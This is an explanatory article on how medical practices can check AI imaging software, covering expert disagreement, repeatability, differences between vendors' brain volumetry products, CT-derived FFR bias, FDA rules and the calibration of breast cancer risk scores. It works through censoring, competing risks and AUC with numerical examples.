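Two experts who trace the same organ will draw different outlines. Kuss and colleagues compared the reference outlines drawn by their trained evaluator with a radiologist's on the scans of 14 patients. Dice scores averaged 0.98 for the fat under the skin, 0.94 for muscle and 0.93 for the fat around the organs. If a program scores 0.94 for muscle against one of these people, it agrees with that person about as well as the other does. A higher score would not prove that the program is more accurate than the experts, since the program may only have learned one expert's habits.

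How researchers combine the experts' outlines also matters. In *Deep Learning-Based Segmentation of Peritoneal Cancer Index Regions from CT Imaging* (2026), three clinical researchers independently outlined regions of the abdomen on the same five CT scans. The study compared each person's outline with the union of the other two (everything at least one of them had included). A union can never be smaller than either outline in it, so this comparison tends to make each person's outline look too small. The three had also helped write the region definitions, so radiologists elsewhere would probably agree less.

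Random disagreement among experts makes software look worse than it is. If the experts' errors are unrelated to the software's, the two kinds of variation add up as squares:

(standard deviation of the differences)² = (software's own)² + (expert's own)²

In the invented liver example, the differences had a standard deviation of 31 ml. If repeated tracings showed that the expert's error had a standard deviation of 20 ml, the software's error would have a standard deviation of √(31² − 20²), or about 24 ml.

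No calculation can remove an error that all the experts share. If every radiologist in the practice includes the gallbladder in the liver, software that correctly leaves it out will appear to underestimate the liver's size. The FDA defines bias as the difference from the true value and says nobody can evaluate it when the true value is unknown. In that case, a study can only estimate the difference from an accepted reference value. Practices can reduce the problem with a written rule for what to include, two people who trace independently, and a third who settles large disagreements.

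### When a change between two scans is real

When a doctor follows one patient over time, a constant bias matters little. If the software overestimates a tumour by 4 ml at both visits, the measured change is still correct. Random variation is a bigger problem because it can look like growth or shrinkage.

To measure repeatability, a practice scans the same patients twice within a short time and compares the results. The patients have to be repositioned and scanned again because rerunning the software on the same images would miss variation from positioning and breathing. According to *Statistical considerations for repeatability and reproducibility of quantitative imaging biomarkers*, such studies are easy with phantoms but difficult with people, who usually have only two scans each because of cost and logistics. If the examination requires contrast dye, the scans may have to be at least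 a day apart so that the dye can clear, and a longer interval makes a real change in the patient more likely. A second CT scan also exposes the patient to more radiation, so a practice may have to search its archive for patients who had two scans close together for other reasons.

In an invented example, five patients with tumours have two scans each, and the two volumes differ by 2, −5, 4, −3 and 6 ml. The within-patient standard deviation is:

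√(sum of squared differences ÷ (2 × number of patients)) = √(90 ÷ 10) = 3 ml

The repeatability coefficient is the largest difference that random variation would normally produce between two measurements of an unchanged tumour. *Repeatability of Quantitative Magnetic Resonance Imaging Biomarkers in the Tibia Bone Marrow*, a study in mice, gives the usual formula:

repeatability coefficient = 2.77 × within-patient standard deviation

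The 2.77 is 1.96 times the square root of 2, because each of the two measurements has its own error. With a standard deviation of 3 ml, the coefficient is 8.3 ml, so a rise from 40 ml in March to 46 ml in June is not enough to show that a tumour has grown. It may have grown, but two measurements of an unchanged tumour would differ by 6 ml or more about 16% of the time, so it is probably sensible to measure again later. A second reading of 50 ml would be good evidence of growth, because the 10 ml difference exceeds the coefficient.

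The precision of the coefficient depends on how many patients the study includes. With five patients, the true value could lie between about 5 and 20 ml, whereas with 35 the range would be about 7 to 11 ml.

When variation grows with the size of the measurement, the threshold for a real change works better as a percentage than as a fixed number. *Multiparametric magnetic resonance imaging for radiotherapy response evaluation* found that these thresholds differed widely between measurements from the same MRI examination. In 13 patients with sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue, T2 (the time over which part of the magnetic signal fades) had to change by 5% to count as a real change, while Ktrans, which describes how quickly contrast dye leaks out of blood vessels, had to change by 65%. A 40% fall in Ktrans after radiotherapy was therefore within ordinary variation in this study, although a doctor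 might reasonably take it as a sign that the treatment was working.

### Different software, different brain

The repeatability coefficient of a measurement or risk score applies only if both scans come from the same scanner and software. If either changes, the practice needs to know the reproducibility, which is usually worse.

Saltarelli, Di Cerbo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Four Commercially Available Artificial Intelligence Software for Brain Volumetry*, ran four commercial products on identical MRI scans of 47 adults with tremor, most of whom had Parkinson's disease. All the scans came from one machine, so neither the patient nor the scanner could explain any difference. Some products may not have returned a usable result for every patient. The average volumes, in millilitres, were:

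| Product | Whole brain | Both hippocampi | Lateral ventricles |
|---|---|---|---|
| icobrain dm | 1,431 | 9.3 | 42.7 |
| mdbrain | 1,130 | 7.2 | 30.0 |
| Neurophet AQUA | 1,077 | 7.5 | 31.2 |
| Pixyl | 1,067 | 8.2 | 34.1 |

If a hospital switched from icobrain dm to Pixyl between two examinations, the average patient's measured brain volume would fall by 25%. The measured volume of the hippocampus, which doctors examine for signs of Alzheimer's disease, would fall by 12%, or by 23% if the hospital switched to mdbrain instead. Changes this large between routine visits would be alarming, even though the switch in software would be their only cause.

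Saltarelli and colleagues had no reference standard, so their study cannot show which product is most accurate. The products may also be measuring different things. The companies do not fully disclose their methods, and "whole brain" may or may not include the cerebellum, the brainstem or the border between the brain and the surrounding fluid.

The paper concludes that the products largely preserve the ranking of patients from small volumes to large. This is well supported for the lateral ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, where the intraclass correlation, a measure of how consistently the products separate patients from one another, was 0.92 out of 1. It was only 0.51 for the whole brain and 0.43 for the frontal lobe. Higher figures in the paper, such as 0.81 for the whole brain, describe the average of all four products, but a hospital normally uses one. The paper's version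 of the statistic ignores constant offsets, so consistently high measurements from one product cannot explain the low values.

Changing the type of scan can have a similar effect. Holzschuh, Rotkopf and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based automated body composition analysis from whole-body MRI and (PET-) CT*, measured muscle in 42 patients with multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, who had CT and MRI scans on the same day. They used related versions of one program for the two scans. The intraclass correlation was 0.98, but MRI gave an average of 2.6 litres less muscle than CT, which averaged about 21 litres. A patient whose muscle had not changed would therefore seem to have lost about an eighth of it if they had CT before treatment and MRI afterwards.

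A radiologist had inspected every outline in that study and rated more than 95% of them sufficient. The inspection found that the program labelled blood vessels in the neck as muscle on CT and left some muscle incompletely outlined on MRI. Holzschuh and colleagues also suspect that the MRI images cut off part of the arms in some patients. But a radiologist who approved nearly all the outlines would have had no reason to expect a gap of 2.6 litres, which the researchers found only by comparing the totals.

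A practice should therefore record the product, its version and the type of scan beside every volume. When it changes one of these, it can run the old and new software on the same scans and calculate the bias and limits of agreement between their measurements. A manufacturer's normal ranges apply only to its own software, so a practice should not use them with another product.

### Blood flow in the heart's arteries

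Given enough time, a radiologist could trace a brain or a liver. No amount of tracing would give the fractional flow reserve (FFR), which describes how much a narrowing in a coronary artery obstructs the blood supply to the heart. A cardiologist measures it by passing a thin wire with a pressure sensor through the narrowing while a drug increases the blood flow:

FFR = pressure beyond the narrowing ÷ pressure in the aorta

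If the pressure is 100 mmHg in the aorta and 76 mmHg beyond a narrowing in a coronary artery, the fractional flow reserve (FFR) is 0.76. Doctors widely treat an FFR of 0.80 or lower as a sign that the narrowing limits blood flow to the heart muscle. They cannot reliably judge whether a narrowing does this from the width of the artery. According to *Advanced quantitative CT for coronary artery disease*, only about half of the narrowings that appear on coronary CT are significant when doctors measure FFR.

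Software can estimate FFR from the CT scan. One method reconstructs the arteries in three dimensions and estimates the total blood flow from the amount of heart muscle. It then divides that flow among the branches and solves the equations of fluid motion to find the pressure at each point. Other programs rely more on deep learning. A radiologist can check whether the software has traced the artery correctly, but cannot see the assumed flow or resistance.

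Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative diagnostic performance and stability of deep learning- and CFD-based CT-FFR*, tested one commercial deep learning program and one commercial CFD program against the pressure wire in 277 arteries of 220 patients at two Chinese hospitals. The people who ran the programs did not know the wire results. The AUC for telling significant narrowings from harmless ones was 0.90 for the deep learning program and 0.89 for the CFD program. Each detected 91.7% of the significant narrowings but wrongly flagged about four in ten harmless ones (specificities of 59% and 63%).

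The study also shows how a bias can improve one result while harming another. In a separate analysis of 162 arteries with wire readings between 0.75 and 0.80, just on the significant side of the threshold, the deep learning program classified 86.4% correctly. Zhou and colleagues regard this as a sign of stable performance on borderline cases. The wire readings averaged 0.774 and the program's averaged 0.686, a bias of −0.088. The standard deviation of the differences was 0.095, so the limits of agreement ran from −0.27 to +0.10. For a wire reading of 0.77, the program could plausibly return anything from 0.50 to 0.87.

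The program read too low, which correctly put most of these arteries below 0.80. With the same spread but no bias, only about 60% of its readings would have fallen below the threshold, assuming a bell curve centred on 0.774. An equal bias in arteries with a true value just above 0.80 would make many harmless narrowings look significant, which would fit the poor result for harmless narrowings overall. The borderline analysis did not include those arteries, so it could not show this.

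A program with zero average bias can still give inaccurate individual readings. *Artificial Intelligence-Derived Fractional Flow Reserve in Routine Clinical Practice* describes a program that estimates FFR from X-ray images taken during catheterization, rather than from CT. In 504 arteries, the average difference between its estimates and the wire measurements was 0.00, but individual differences commonly ranged from −0.15 to +0.15. An artery with a reading of 0.85 could therefore have a true value of 0.75.

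Such results depend as much on the choice of patients as on the software. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 186 of the 220 patients had a significant narrowing, and 82% of the deep learning program's positive results were correct. Suppose a hospital uses the program on 100 narrowings, half of them significant, the share given in the review of coronary CT. The program would flag about 46 of the 50 significant narrowings and about 20 of the other 50, so 46 of its 66 positive results, or 70%, would be correct.

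Zhou and colleagues also excluded patients with stents, completely blocked arteries or poor images. *Cardiac CT in the Era of Precision Cardiology* summarizes older trials of CT-based FFR. The method correctly cleared 54% of harmless narrowings in the DeFACTO trial and 79% in the later NXT trial, which had stricter image requirements and newer algorithms. Image quality may explain part of the difference. A hospital that accepts blurred scans should not expect to match the results of a study that excluded them.

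### What the FDA requires of measurement software

In June 2026, the FDA added a section on machine-learning measurement software, 21 CFR 892.2055, to the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), the order took effect on 17 June and codified a decision the FDA had made on 24 February 2023. That decision concerned a Caption Health program that uses ultrasound images to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat.

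The regulation puts such software in class II, the FDA's middle category of risk, and sets special conditions for it. The manufacturer must describe the algorithm, its limitations and its training data. It must also test performance with objective measures, such as Bland-Altman plots and the Dice coefficient. The test data must be independent of the training data and include enough cases from important subgroups, such as patients with other diseases or images from different equipment, to estimate performance and its uncertainty in each.

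The product's labelling must then describe the patients and scanners the manufacturer tested, give the results with confidence intervals, and list the situations in which the software may fail. A practice needs this information before it designs its own test.

The section applies only to products with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications that the FDA approves in advance so that the manufacturer can make them later under agreed conditions. In July 2020, the FDA cleared an earlier version of Caption Health's program, which had no such plan, under a different section, 892.2050. A liver-volume program without a plan would also fall outside the new section. The 2022 guidance covers a much wider range of measuring software, but its recommendations are not binding.

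The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* describes the evidence behind the 2023 decision. Caption Health had tested the program on 186 ultrasound studies from three US institutions, using measurements by expert cardiologists as the reference standard. It reported the root mean square deviation (RMSD), which combines bias and random error in one number:

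RMSD = √(sum of squared differences ÷ number of patients)

The RMSD was 7.21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.62 to 7.74), against a limit of 9.2 that the company had set in advance. The program passed comfortably, but an RMSD of this size allows large errors in individual patients. If the bias was zero, about 95% of the program's results would fall within 14 points of the expert's. When the program reports an ejection fraction of 40%, the expert might have found anything from 26%, a badly weakened heart, to 54%, a normal one. Some of that spread comes from errors in the experts' own measurements. The program also displays an expected error beside each result, such as ±6%, the kind of information the FDA's guidance recommends.

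The FDA found no statistically significant differences between subgroups, including types of ultrasound machine, but this is weak evidence for machines that supplied few studies. One model supplied 90 of the 186 studies, while another supplied four and another only two, so a clinic that owns the last of these has almost no evidence about its own equipment.

Caption Health submitted its request in September 2022 without new performance testing, because only the change plan was new. The plan allows the company to retrain the program on more data, among other changes, and one of the conditions is again an RMSD within 9.2 points. An update could meet that condition and still be noticeably less accurate than the tested version, though the plan's other conditions may prevent this. The company must record each change in a version history and explain how it will inform users. The regulation sets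 no maximum error for measurement software in general and does not require hospitals to test it locally, so each practice has to decide whether 14 points, or 100 ml, is good enough.

### Auditing a random sample in use

The practice has to keep checking the software once it is in use, because its accuracy may drift. The practice first defines a failure, for example a liver volume that differs by more than 10% from an expert's tracing. It then has an expert trace a sample of scans. The sample must be random, because radiologists who choose the cases themselves may avoid the difficult ones or send only those that look odd.

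Suppose the practice audits 60 scans and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be about 5%. If 5% of all volumes were failures, the chance that one random scan would pass is 0.95, and the chance that all 60 would pass is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or 4.6%. A clean audit would be unlikely at that failure rate, but not impossible. A convenient shortcut gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

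highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of scans audited

For 60 scans, this gives 5%, which would mean two wrong volumes a day at a practice that does 40 scans a day. To bring the figure down to 1%, the practice would need 300 scans without a failure, which would take 150 hours to trace. If it finds two failures among 60 scans, the best estimate is 3.3%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 11.5%.

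The practice can save time by tracing only every fifth slice of the liver and multiplying the total area by five times the slice spacing. A liver that appears on 60 slices would then need 12 outlines and about six minutes, so an audit of 60 patients would take six hours instead of 30. The shortcut adds some error, which the practice can estimate by trying the shortcut on livers it has already traced in full.

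An audit of the whole practice can also miss a problem with one scanner. If a new machine performs 5% of the examinations, a random sample of 60 will include about three scans from it. Three correct volumes are little evidence that the software works on that machine, so the practice should draw a separate sample from any new scanner or protocol. It should also keep the scans it has traced. When the manufacturer updates the software, the practice can run the new version on those scans and compare the volumes with the old tracings within a day.

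## Why a risk score must wait for outcomes

A practice can check its software's liver volumes within weeks, but to test a five-year cancer risk score, it has to wait until some of its patients develop cancer and then compare the number of cancers with the number the scores predicted.

### What one woman's outcome can show

Suppose software gives a woman a 3% risk of breast cancer within five years, and she develops it in the third year. The score may still have been right, because about 30 in every 1,000 women with that risk develop cancer. If she had stayed well, she might have been one of the other 970. One patient's outcome could disprove only a score of 0% or 100%.

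Her outcome carries a little information. Suppose her true risk was either 3% or 6%. Cancer would be twice as likely at 6%, so a diagnosis would be weak evidence that the score was too low. Five healthy years would barely favour 3% over 6%, because her chance of staying well would be 97% or 94%. Since most women stay well, a practice needs the outcomes of many women to check the score.

Chance affects groups too. If every woman has the same true risk, the share who develop cancer will fall within this range about 95% of the time:

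range = risk ± 1.96 × √(risk × (1 − risk) ÷ number of women)

For 1,000 women with a risk of 3%, the range is 3% ± 1.1 percentage points, or roughly 19 to 41 cancers. For 10,000 women, it is 3% ± 0.3 points. Suppose the software reports 3% for women whose true risk is 4%. Among 1,000 women, about 40 would develop cancer, which is within the range for 3%, so the practice could easily miss the error. Among 10,000, about 400 would develop cancer, whereas a true risk of 3% would rarely produce more than 333.

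Few practices have 10,000 women with a score near 3%. *Comparison of Mammography AI Algorithms with a Clinical Risk Model* (Arasu, Habel and Achacoso, 2023) studied women in northern California whose 2016 mammograms showed no cancer. Of 324,009 eligible women, 4,584 (1.4%) developed breast cancer over about five years. At that rate, a practice that scored 10,000 women would see about 140 cancers, spread across all levels of risk.

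### How long the answer takes

If a woman receives a five-year risk score in January 2026 and stays well, her outcome is not settled until January 2031. A practice that scores women throughout 2026 has to wait until the end of 2031 for the last outcomes. It then has to find out which women were diagnosed with cancer. Arasu and colleagues used a tracking system at Kaiser Permanente, which insures and treats its patients. The system identifies cancers within a month of diagnosis, faster than the organisation's own tumour registry. A practice without such a system has to add a registry's delay to the five years.

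On 30 May 2025, the FDA (2025) authorised Clairity's Allix5, a program that estimates five-year breast cancer risk from a mammogram. Even a woman scored that day would not reach the five-year mark until the end of May 2030. Until then, researchers can test the program's five-year accuracy only on older mammograms whose outcomes doctors already know.

By the time the outcomes arrive, the practice may have different software, scanners and patients. A change of scanner alone can affect how well a program performs. Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, ran four risk programs on 112,621 UK mammograms from 2014 to 2017, under an agreement not to reveal which program produced which results. Three of the programs each performed about equally well on Philips and GE machines, but the fourth had an AUC of 0.62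 on Philips and 0.68 on GE. If a practice using a program like the fourth replaced its scanners halfway through the wait, its result would partly reflect performance on machines it no longer owned.

### Which cancers count, and from when

A practice has to decide what to count before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to choose the definition that makes the score look best. One choice is whether to include ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Arasu and colleagues included it, and the 801 cases of DCIS raised their cancer count by 21%, to 4,584. If a score predicts only invasive cancer, a practice that also counts DCIS will think the score underestimates the risk.

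Recurrences raise a similar problem. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts both first breast cancers and recurrences, described in *Predicting short- to long-term breast cancer risk from longitudinal mammographic screening history*. About half of the examinations in their hospital's dataset came from women who had already had breast cancer, so results for the whole dataset may not apply to women who have never had it.

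The practice also needs a way to find the cancers. *Breast cancer risk assessment for screening*, which tested two-year predictions, required a pathology report and used linked screening records to find cancers that appeared between screenings. A practice that looks only in its own files will miss cancers in women who went elsewhere. If a hypothetical practice missed one cancer in five, women correctly given a 3% risk would have a recorded cancer rate of only 2.4%.

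The date of the cancer is harder to establish, because a tumour grows for some time before it is diagnosed, and the date of diagnosis often depends on when someone next looks. The UK invites women for screening every three years. In Rothwell and colleagues' data, the next round of screening found 613 of the 1,225 later cancers, half of them between day 1,067 and day 1,127. About a quarter of all the cancers in five years were thus diagnosed within the same 60 days, although many had presumably been growing for much longer. A count that stopped a month short of three years would have missed about three-quarters of those 613 cancers.

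For the same reason, two countries could record different five-year rates in women with identical tumours. A woman screened every year has several more mammograms within the five years, while a woman in the UK programme usually has one more, after three years, and her next is in the sixth year. A score that matches the observed rate in one country could therefore look too high or too low in the other.

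According to the FDA's description, Allix5 predicts the probability that a woman will "receive a diagnosis of breast cancer or develop breast cancer" within five years. A tumour that begins in the fourth year and is diagnosed in the sixth would meet the second condition but not the first. The FDA requires manufacturers of such scores to justify their reference standard and to adjust for uncertainty about when the disease began. If a woman has a clear mammogram in 2028 and a cancer in 2030, the cancer probably became detectable between the two, but nobody knows when. The simplest approach for a practice is to count cancers by date of diagnosis, which is in the record, and to ask whether the manufacturer did the same.

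### Patients who leave

Some women move away or change insurer before the five years are over. The practice knows that they had no diagnosed cancer when they left, but not what happened afterwards. Incomplete knowledge of whether or when an event happened is called censoring.

Suppose a practice scores 1,000 women, and ten develop cancer in the first two and a half years. At the midpoint, 300 of the others leave. Ten of those who remain develop cancer in the second half. From these invented figures, the practice could calculate three different five-year risks:

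| Method | Calculation | Five-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by everyone | 20 ÷ 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Divide by those not lost | 20 ÷ 700 | 2.9% |
| Survival estimate | 1 − (990 ÷ 1,000) × (680 ÷ 690) | 2.4% |

Dividing the number of cancers by all 1,000 women assumes that none of the 300 who left developed cancer afterward, so the result is probably too low. Dividing by the 700 who stayed probably gives a result that is too high. The practice watched all 1,000 women during the first half and would have counted any cancer among the 300 in that time, but dividing by 700 leaves out the years those 300 women were healthy.

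The survival (Kaplan-Meier) estimate includes each woman for as long as the practice observed her. In the first half, 990 of 1,000 women remained free of cancer. After 300 left, 690 were still under observation, and 680 of them remained free of cancer to the end. Multiplying the two cancer-free shares (990/1,000 and 680/690) gives 97.6%, so the estimated risk is 2.4%. This is the same as assuming that the women who left had the same risk in the second half as those who stayed, which would mean about four cancers that the practice never saw.

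If the software had predicted 2.4%, it would seem to overestimate the risk by a fifth if the practice divided by everyone, and to underestimate it by about a sixth if the practice divided by 700. The survival estimate can be wrong too. If the women who left had twice the risk of those who stayed, perhaps because some went to a specialist centre with a suspicious lump, the true figure would be 2.9%. The practice could not discover this from its own records, but it might from a regional cancer registry.

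Arasu and colleagues lost far fewer patients than this. Of the 13,435 women in their random sample who did not develop cancer, 940 left the health plan and 269 died before the study ended, a total of 9%. But half the women in the sample had belonged to the plan for about 18 years or more before their mammogram. An independent imaging centre, whose patients can easily go elsewhere, would probably lose more.

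### Patients who die of something else

A woman who dies of a heart attack in the second year also disappears from the practice's records, but she can no longer develop breast cancer. If all 300 women in the example above had died at the midpoint instead of leaving, exactly 20 of the 1,000 would have developed cancer, and 2.0% would be correct. The Kaplan-Meier method would still give 2.4%, because it treats the women who died as if they could have developed cancer later.

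*Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation* recommends a different calculation, the cumulative incidence function, when other events can rule out the one that a score predicts. It multiplies the cancer rate in each period by the share of patients who are still alive and free of cancer when the period begins. *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models* gives the general formula, known as the Aalen-Johansen estimator. If 150 of the 300 women had died and 150 had left, 840 of the original 1,000 would have been alive and free of cancer at the midpoint, and the calculation would be:

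five-year risk = 1.0% + 84% × (10 ÷ 690) = 2.2%

The difference grows with time and with the number of deaths. *Standard and competing risk analysis of the effect of albuminuria* used both methods to estimate the risk of dying from cancer in people with type 2 diabetes. For those who also had albumin in the urine, a sign of kidney damage, the two estimates were similar for the first two or three years, but by nine years the risk was 10.7% by Kaplan-Meier and 8.6% after allowing for other causes of death.

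In Arasu and colleagues' sample of women attending breast screening, about 2% died without developing breast cancer. Adjusting for these deaths would change a 3% risk by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. Adjustment matters more for a ten-year risk of heart disease in patients in their seventies. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* suggests allowing for competing events when they affect more than 10% of patients or are at least as common as the event of interest. The breast screening sample meets the second condition, with 269 deaths and 193 cancers, so the rule would call for adjustment there even though it would make almost no difference.

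A practice should also find out how the manufacturer estimated risk. The Kaplan-Meier method estimates the risk of the event if nothing else could happen first, whereas the Aalen-Johansen method estimates the share of people who will actually have the event. A patient who asks about her chances presumably wants the Aalen-Johansen estimate.

### Cancers that were already there

A program can appear to predict cancer when it is detecting a tumour that is already visible. If doctors diagnose the tumour a month after the mammogram, the diagnosis counts as a cancer within five years, and a high score looks like a successful prediction.

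Wang, Tan and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. They tested several models on 6,311 examinations, of which 869 were followed by a cancer diagnosis within five years, 511 of them within the first year. For comparison, they treated the radiologists' BI-RADS category as a risk score, and it had a five-year AUC of 0.70, which would be respectable for a risk model. When they left out the first-year cancers, its AUC was 0.51, about the same as chance. The radiologists had been rating how suspicious the image looked that day, and their ratings had an AUC of 0.83 for cancers in the first year.

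The AUC for a mixture of early and later cancers is roughly the average of the two separate AUCs, weighted by the number of cancers in each group:

five-year AUC ≈ (511 × 0.83 + 358 × 0.51) ÷ 869 = 0.70

A practice that saw only the 0.70 could not tell that the ratings were useless for the later cancers. The AI models also lost accuracy when the first-year cancers were excluded, though less severely. Accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.60 for a model that used a single examination, and from 0.82 to 0.72 for the researchers' own model, which also uses up to five earlier examinations and information such as family history.

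Other studies also mix mammograms taken at diagnosis with earlier ones. In *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction*, 1,718 of the 4,002 mammograms in the cancer group dated from the time of diagnosis. The AUC was 0.90 for one-year risk and 0.78 for four-year risk, and both figures included those mammograms.

Researchers can reduce the problem by testing only mammograms that radiologists read as negative, but they cannot remove it this way because radiologists overlook some cancers. Rothwell and colleagues used only negative mammograms and found that all four programs did better on interval cancers, which cause symptoms before the next screening, than on later ones. The best program's AUC was 0.77 for interval cancers and 0.69 for later ones. Rothwell and colleagues suggest that the programs may be detecting subtle signs of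 disease that the radiologists missed. The lower AUC for later cancers does not prove this, since forecasts are usually less accurate over longer periods.

Testing a program designed only to detect cancer gives a better idea of how much prediction depends on detection. Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models*, ran two detection programs and two risk programs on Swedish mammograms. They calculated the AUC for three groups of cancers:

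| Program | Found at this screening or before the next | Found between screenings only | Found later, up to seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA Detection | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Transpara Detection | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Mirai (risk) | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Transpara Risk | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Every program did worse the longer after the mammogram the cancer was found. Transpara Detection did about as well as Mirai, an academic program that predicts risk for up to five years, even on cancers that doctors found at least one screening round later. Mirai's developers trained it on mammograms that included visible cancers, so it may have learned mainly to look for early tumours. Transpara's developers trained Transpara Risk only on mammograms that radiologists had read as negative, and it did better on both interval and later cancers. The data came from one country and one make of scanner,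 and Transpara Risk was a research version, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

Some of the information in a mammogram seems to remain predictive for years. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection* describes a detection program that could estimate the risk of future cancer from Norwegian mammograms taken four to six years before diagnosis. It did at least as well as established risk calculators based on factors such as age and family history. The program might be detecting very slow-growing tumours or features of healthy tissue that raise the risk, but we cannot tell which from the AUC.

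A practice should therefore ask for results on first-year cancers separately from later ones. In Arasu and colleagues' study, five AI programs had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67 over the full five years. For the first year alone, the range was 0.67 to 0.71, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Ability of Mammography AI Algorithms to Predict Breast Cancer Risk*. One year is a sensible dividing line where women have a mammogram every year. In the UK, more than three-quarters of the interval cancers in Rothwell and colleagues' data appeared after the first year, so it makes more sense there to separate cancers that appear before the next screening from those found at that screening or later.

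The term "interval cancer" covers different periods in different studies. Arasu and colleagues used it for cancers in the first year; Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues for cancers between 60 days and two years; and Rothwell and colleagues for cancers that appeared before the next three-yearly screening.

The two kinds of success call for different care. If a program mainly finds overlooked tumours, a high score is a reason to offer an MRI scan soon, which could be very valuable. But a low score from such a program gives little support for telling a woman that she can safely wait longer between mammograms. To support that advice, the program has to predict the later cancers well. In the UK data, the 4% of women with the highest scores from the best program included 27.5% of those who developed interval cancers, but only 14.4% of those whose cancers caused symptoms after the next screening round.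 The second figure is still more than three times what choosing women at random would achieve.

### Why lung nodules take less time

Some malignancy scores can be checked sooner because they assess whether something on the image is already cancer on the day of the scan. RevealAI-Lung, which the FDA cleared on 30 January 2026, scores lung nodules between 6 and 15 mm across that doctors find by chance on a CT scan. According to the FDA summary that Innolitics (2026) reproduces, the company confirmed each diagnosis by pathology or, for harmless nodules, by two years of follow-up imaging. A biopsy can provide a diagnosis within days, and a nodule scored in January 2026 would normally have a diagnosis by January 2028, three years before a five-year breast cancer score from the same month could be checked.

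Radiologists can see the nodule, but they may not be able to tell whether it is cancer. In the company's test, ten radiologists judged 108 nodules, with the harmless and cancerous ones matched for size. Their average AUC was 0.54 without the software and 0.72 with it. A practice therefore needs the later diagnoses to check this kind of score.

The company describes the score as a relative risk score, which is not the probability that a nodule is cancer. The software displays how many harmless and cancerous nodules in a reference database had similar scores. A practice would have to work out from its own patients what share of nodules at each score are cancer.

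The shorter wait also leaves some patients out. The company tested the software on 675 patients from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and required either a pathology result or two years of imaging for each. Cancer was present in 276 of them, or 41%. The requirement excludes anyone who had no biopsy and did not return for scans, and many of those people probably had small nodules that raised no concern. If so, cancer would be less common among all the nodules a practice scores than among those whose outcomes it can confirm.

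## How to calculate whether predicted risks match outcomes

A practice can compare predicted risks with outcomes by simple arithmetic once it knows which of the women it scored have developed breast cancer. In a hypothetical example, software gave each of 10,000 women a five-year risk of 1%, 2% or 5%, and the practice followed all of them for five years.

| Predicted risk | Women | Expected cancers | Observed cancers | Observed risk | Observed ÷ expected |
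|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 60 | 48 | 0.8% | 0.80 |
| 2% | 3,000 | 60 | 66 | 2.2% | 1.10 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 71 | 7.1% | 1.42 |
| All | 10,000 | 170 | 185 | 1.85% | 1.09 |

The expected number of cancers in each row is the number of women multiplied by their predicted risk. Real software returns many different risks, and the expected number is then the sum of every woman's individual risk. Dividing the observed total by the expected total gives the observed-to-expected ratio, here 185 ÷ 170, or 1.09. A ratio above 1 means that the software underestimated the risk, and a ratio below 1 means that it overestimated it. The 95% interval around the ratio is:

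limits = ratio × e^(±1.96 × √((1 − observed risk) ÷ observed cancers))

This gives 0.94 to 1.26, so the 15 extra cancers could easily be due to chance. A practice that stopped here would conclude that the software was well calibrated.

Two errors largely cancel in the total. Women with a predicted risk of 1% had a fifth fewer cancers than expected, and women with a predicted risk of 5% had 42% more. The intervals for the three rows are 0.60 to 1.06, 0.87 to 1.40 and 1.13 to 1.78. Only the last excludes 1, so the practice has good evidence of an error only in the highest-risk group. Doctors are also most likely to change the care of women in this group because of the score.

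### Why a good AUC does not justify quoting a percentage

The AUC uses only the order of the scores. To calculate it, the practice pairs every woman who developed cancer with every woman who did not, which makes 185 × 9,815 = 1,815,775 pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the woman with cancer had the higher score, as a half if the scores were equal, and as 0 if hers was lower. Each of the 71 women with cancer in the 5% row, for example, outranks all 8,886 healthy women in the other two rows. Across the table, the woman with cancer had the higher score in 1,023,738 pairs and the same score in 545,299:

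AUC = (1,023,738 + ½ × 545,299) ÷ 1,815,775 = 0.71

*A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) gives a formula by the statistician Robert Newcombe for the standard error of the AUC. With N for the number of women, it can be written as:

standard error = √(AUC × (1 − AUC) × [1 + (N ÷ 2 − 1) × ((1 − AUC) ÷ (2 − AUC) + AUC ÷ (1 + AUC))] ÷ number of pairs)

Here the standard error is 0.019, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.75.

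Suppose a faulty update doubles every prediction, so that the three groups receive 2%, 4% and 10%. The predictions keep the same order, so the AUC is still 0.71. But the expected number of cancers rises to 340, and the observed-to-expected ratio falls to 185 ÷ 340, or 0.54. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change its AUC, but it would put even a woman at extremely high risk below the threshold for advanced surgery.

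A doctor who knows only that the AUC is 0.71 therefore can't tell a patient whether her risk is 5% or 10%. The doctor can tell her how her score ranks, for example that it is higher than most women's. To quote a percentage, the doctor needs evidence that women with her score developed cancer at about that rate. In the table, 7.1% of the women in the group that includes a score of 5% developed cancer.

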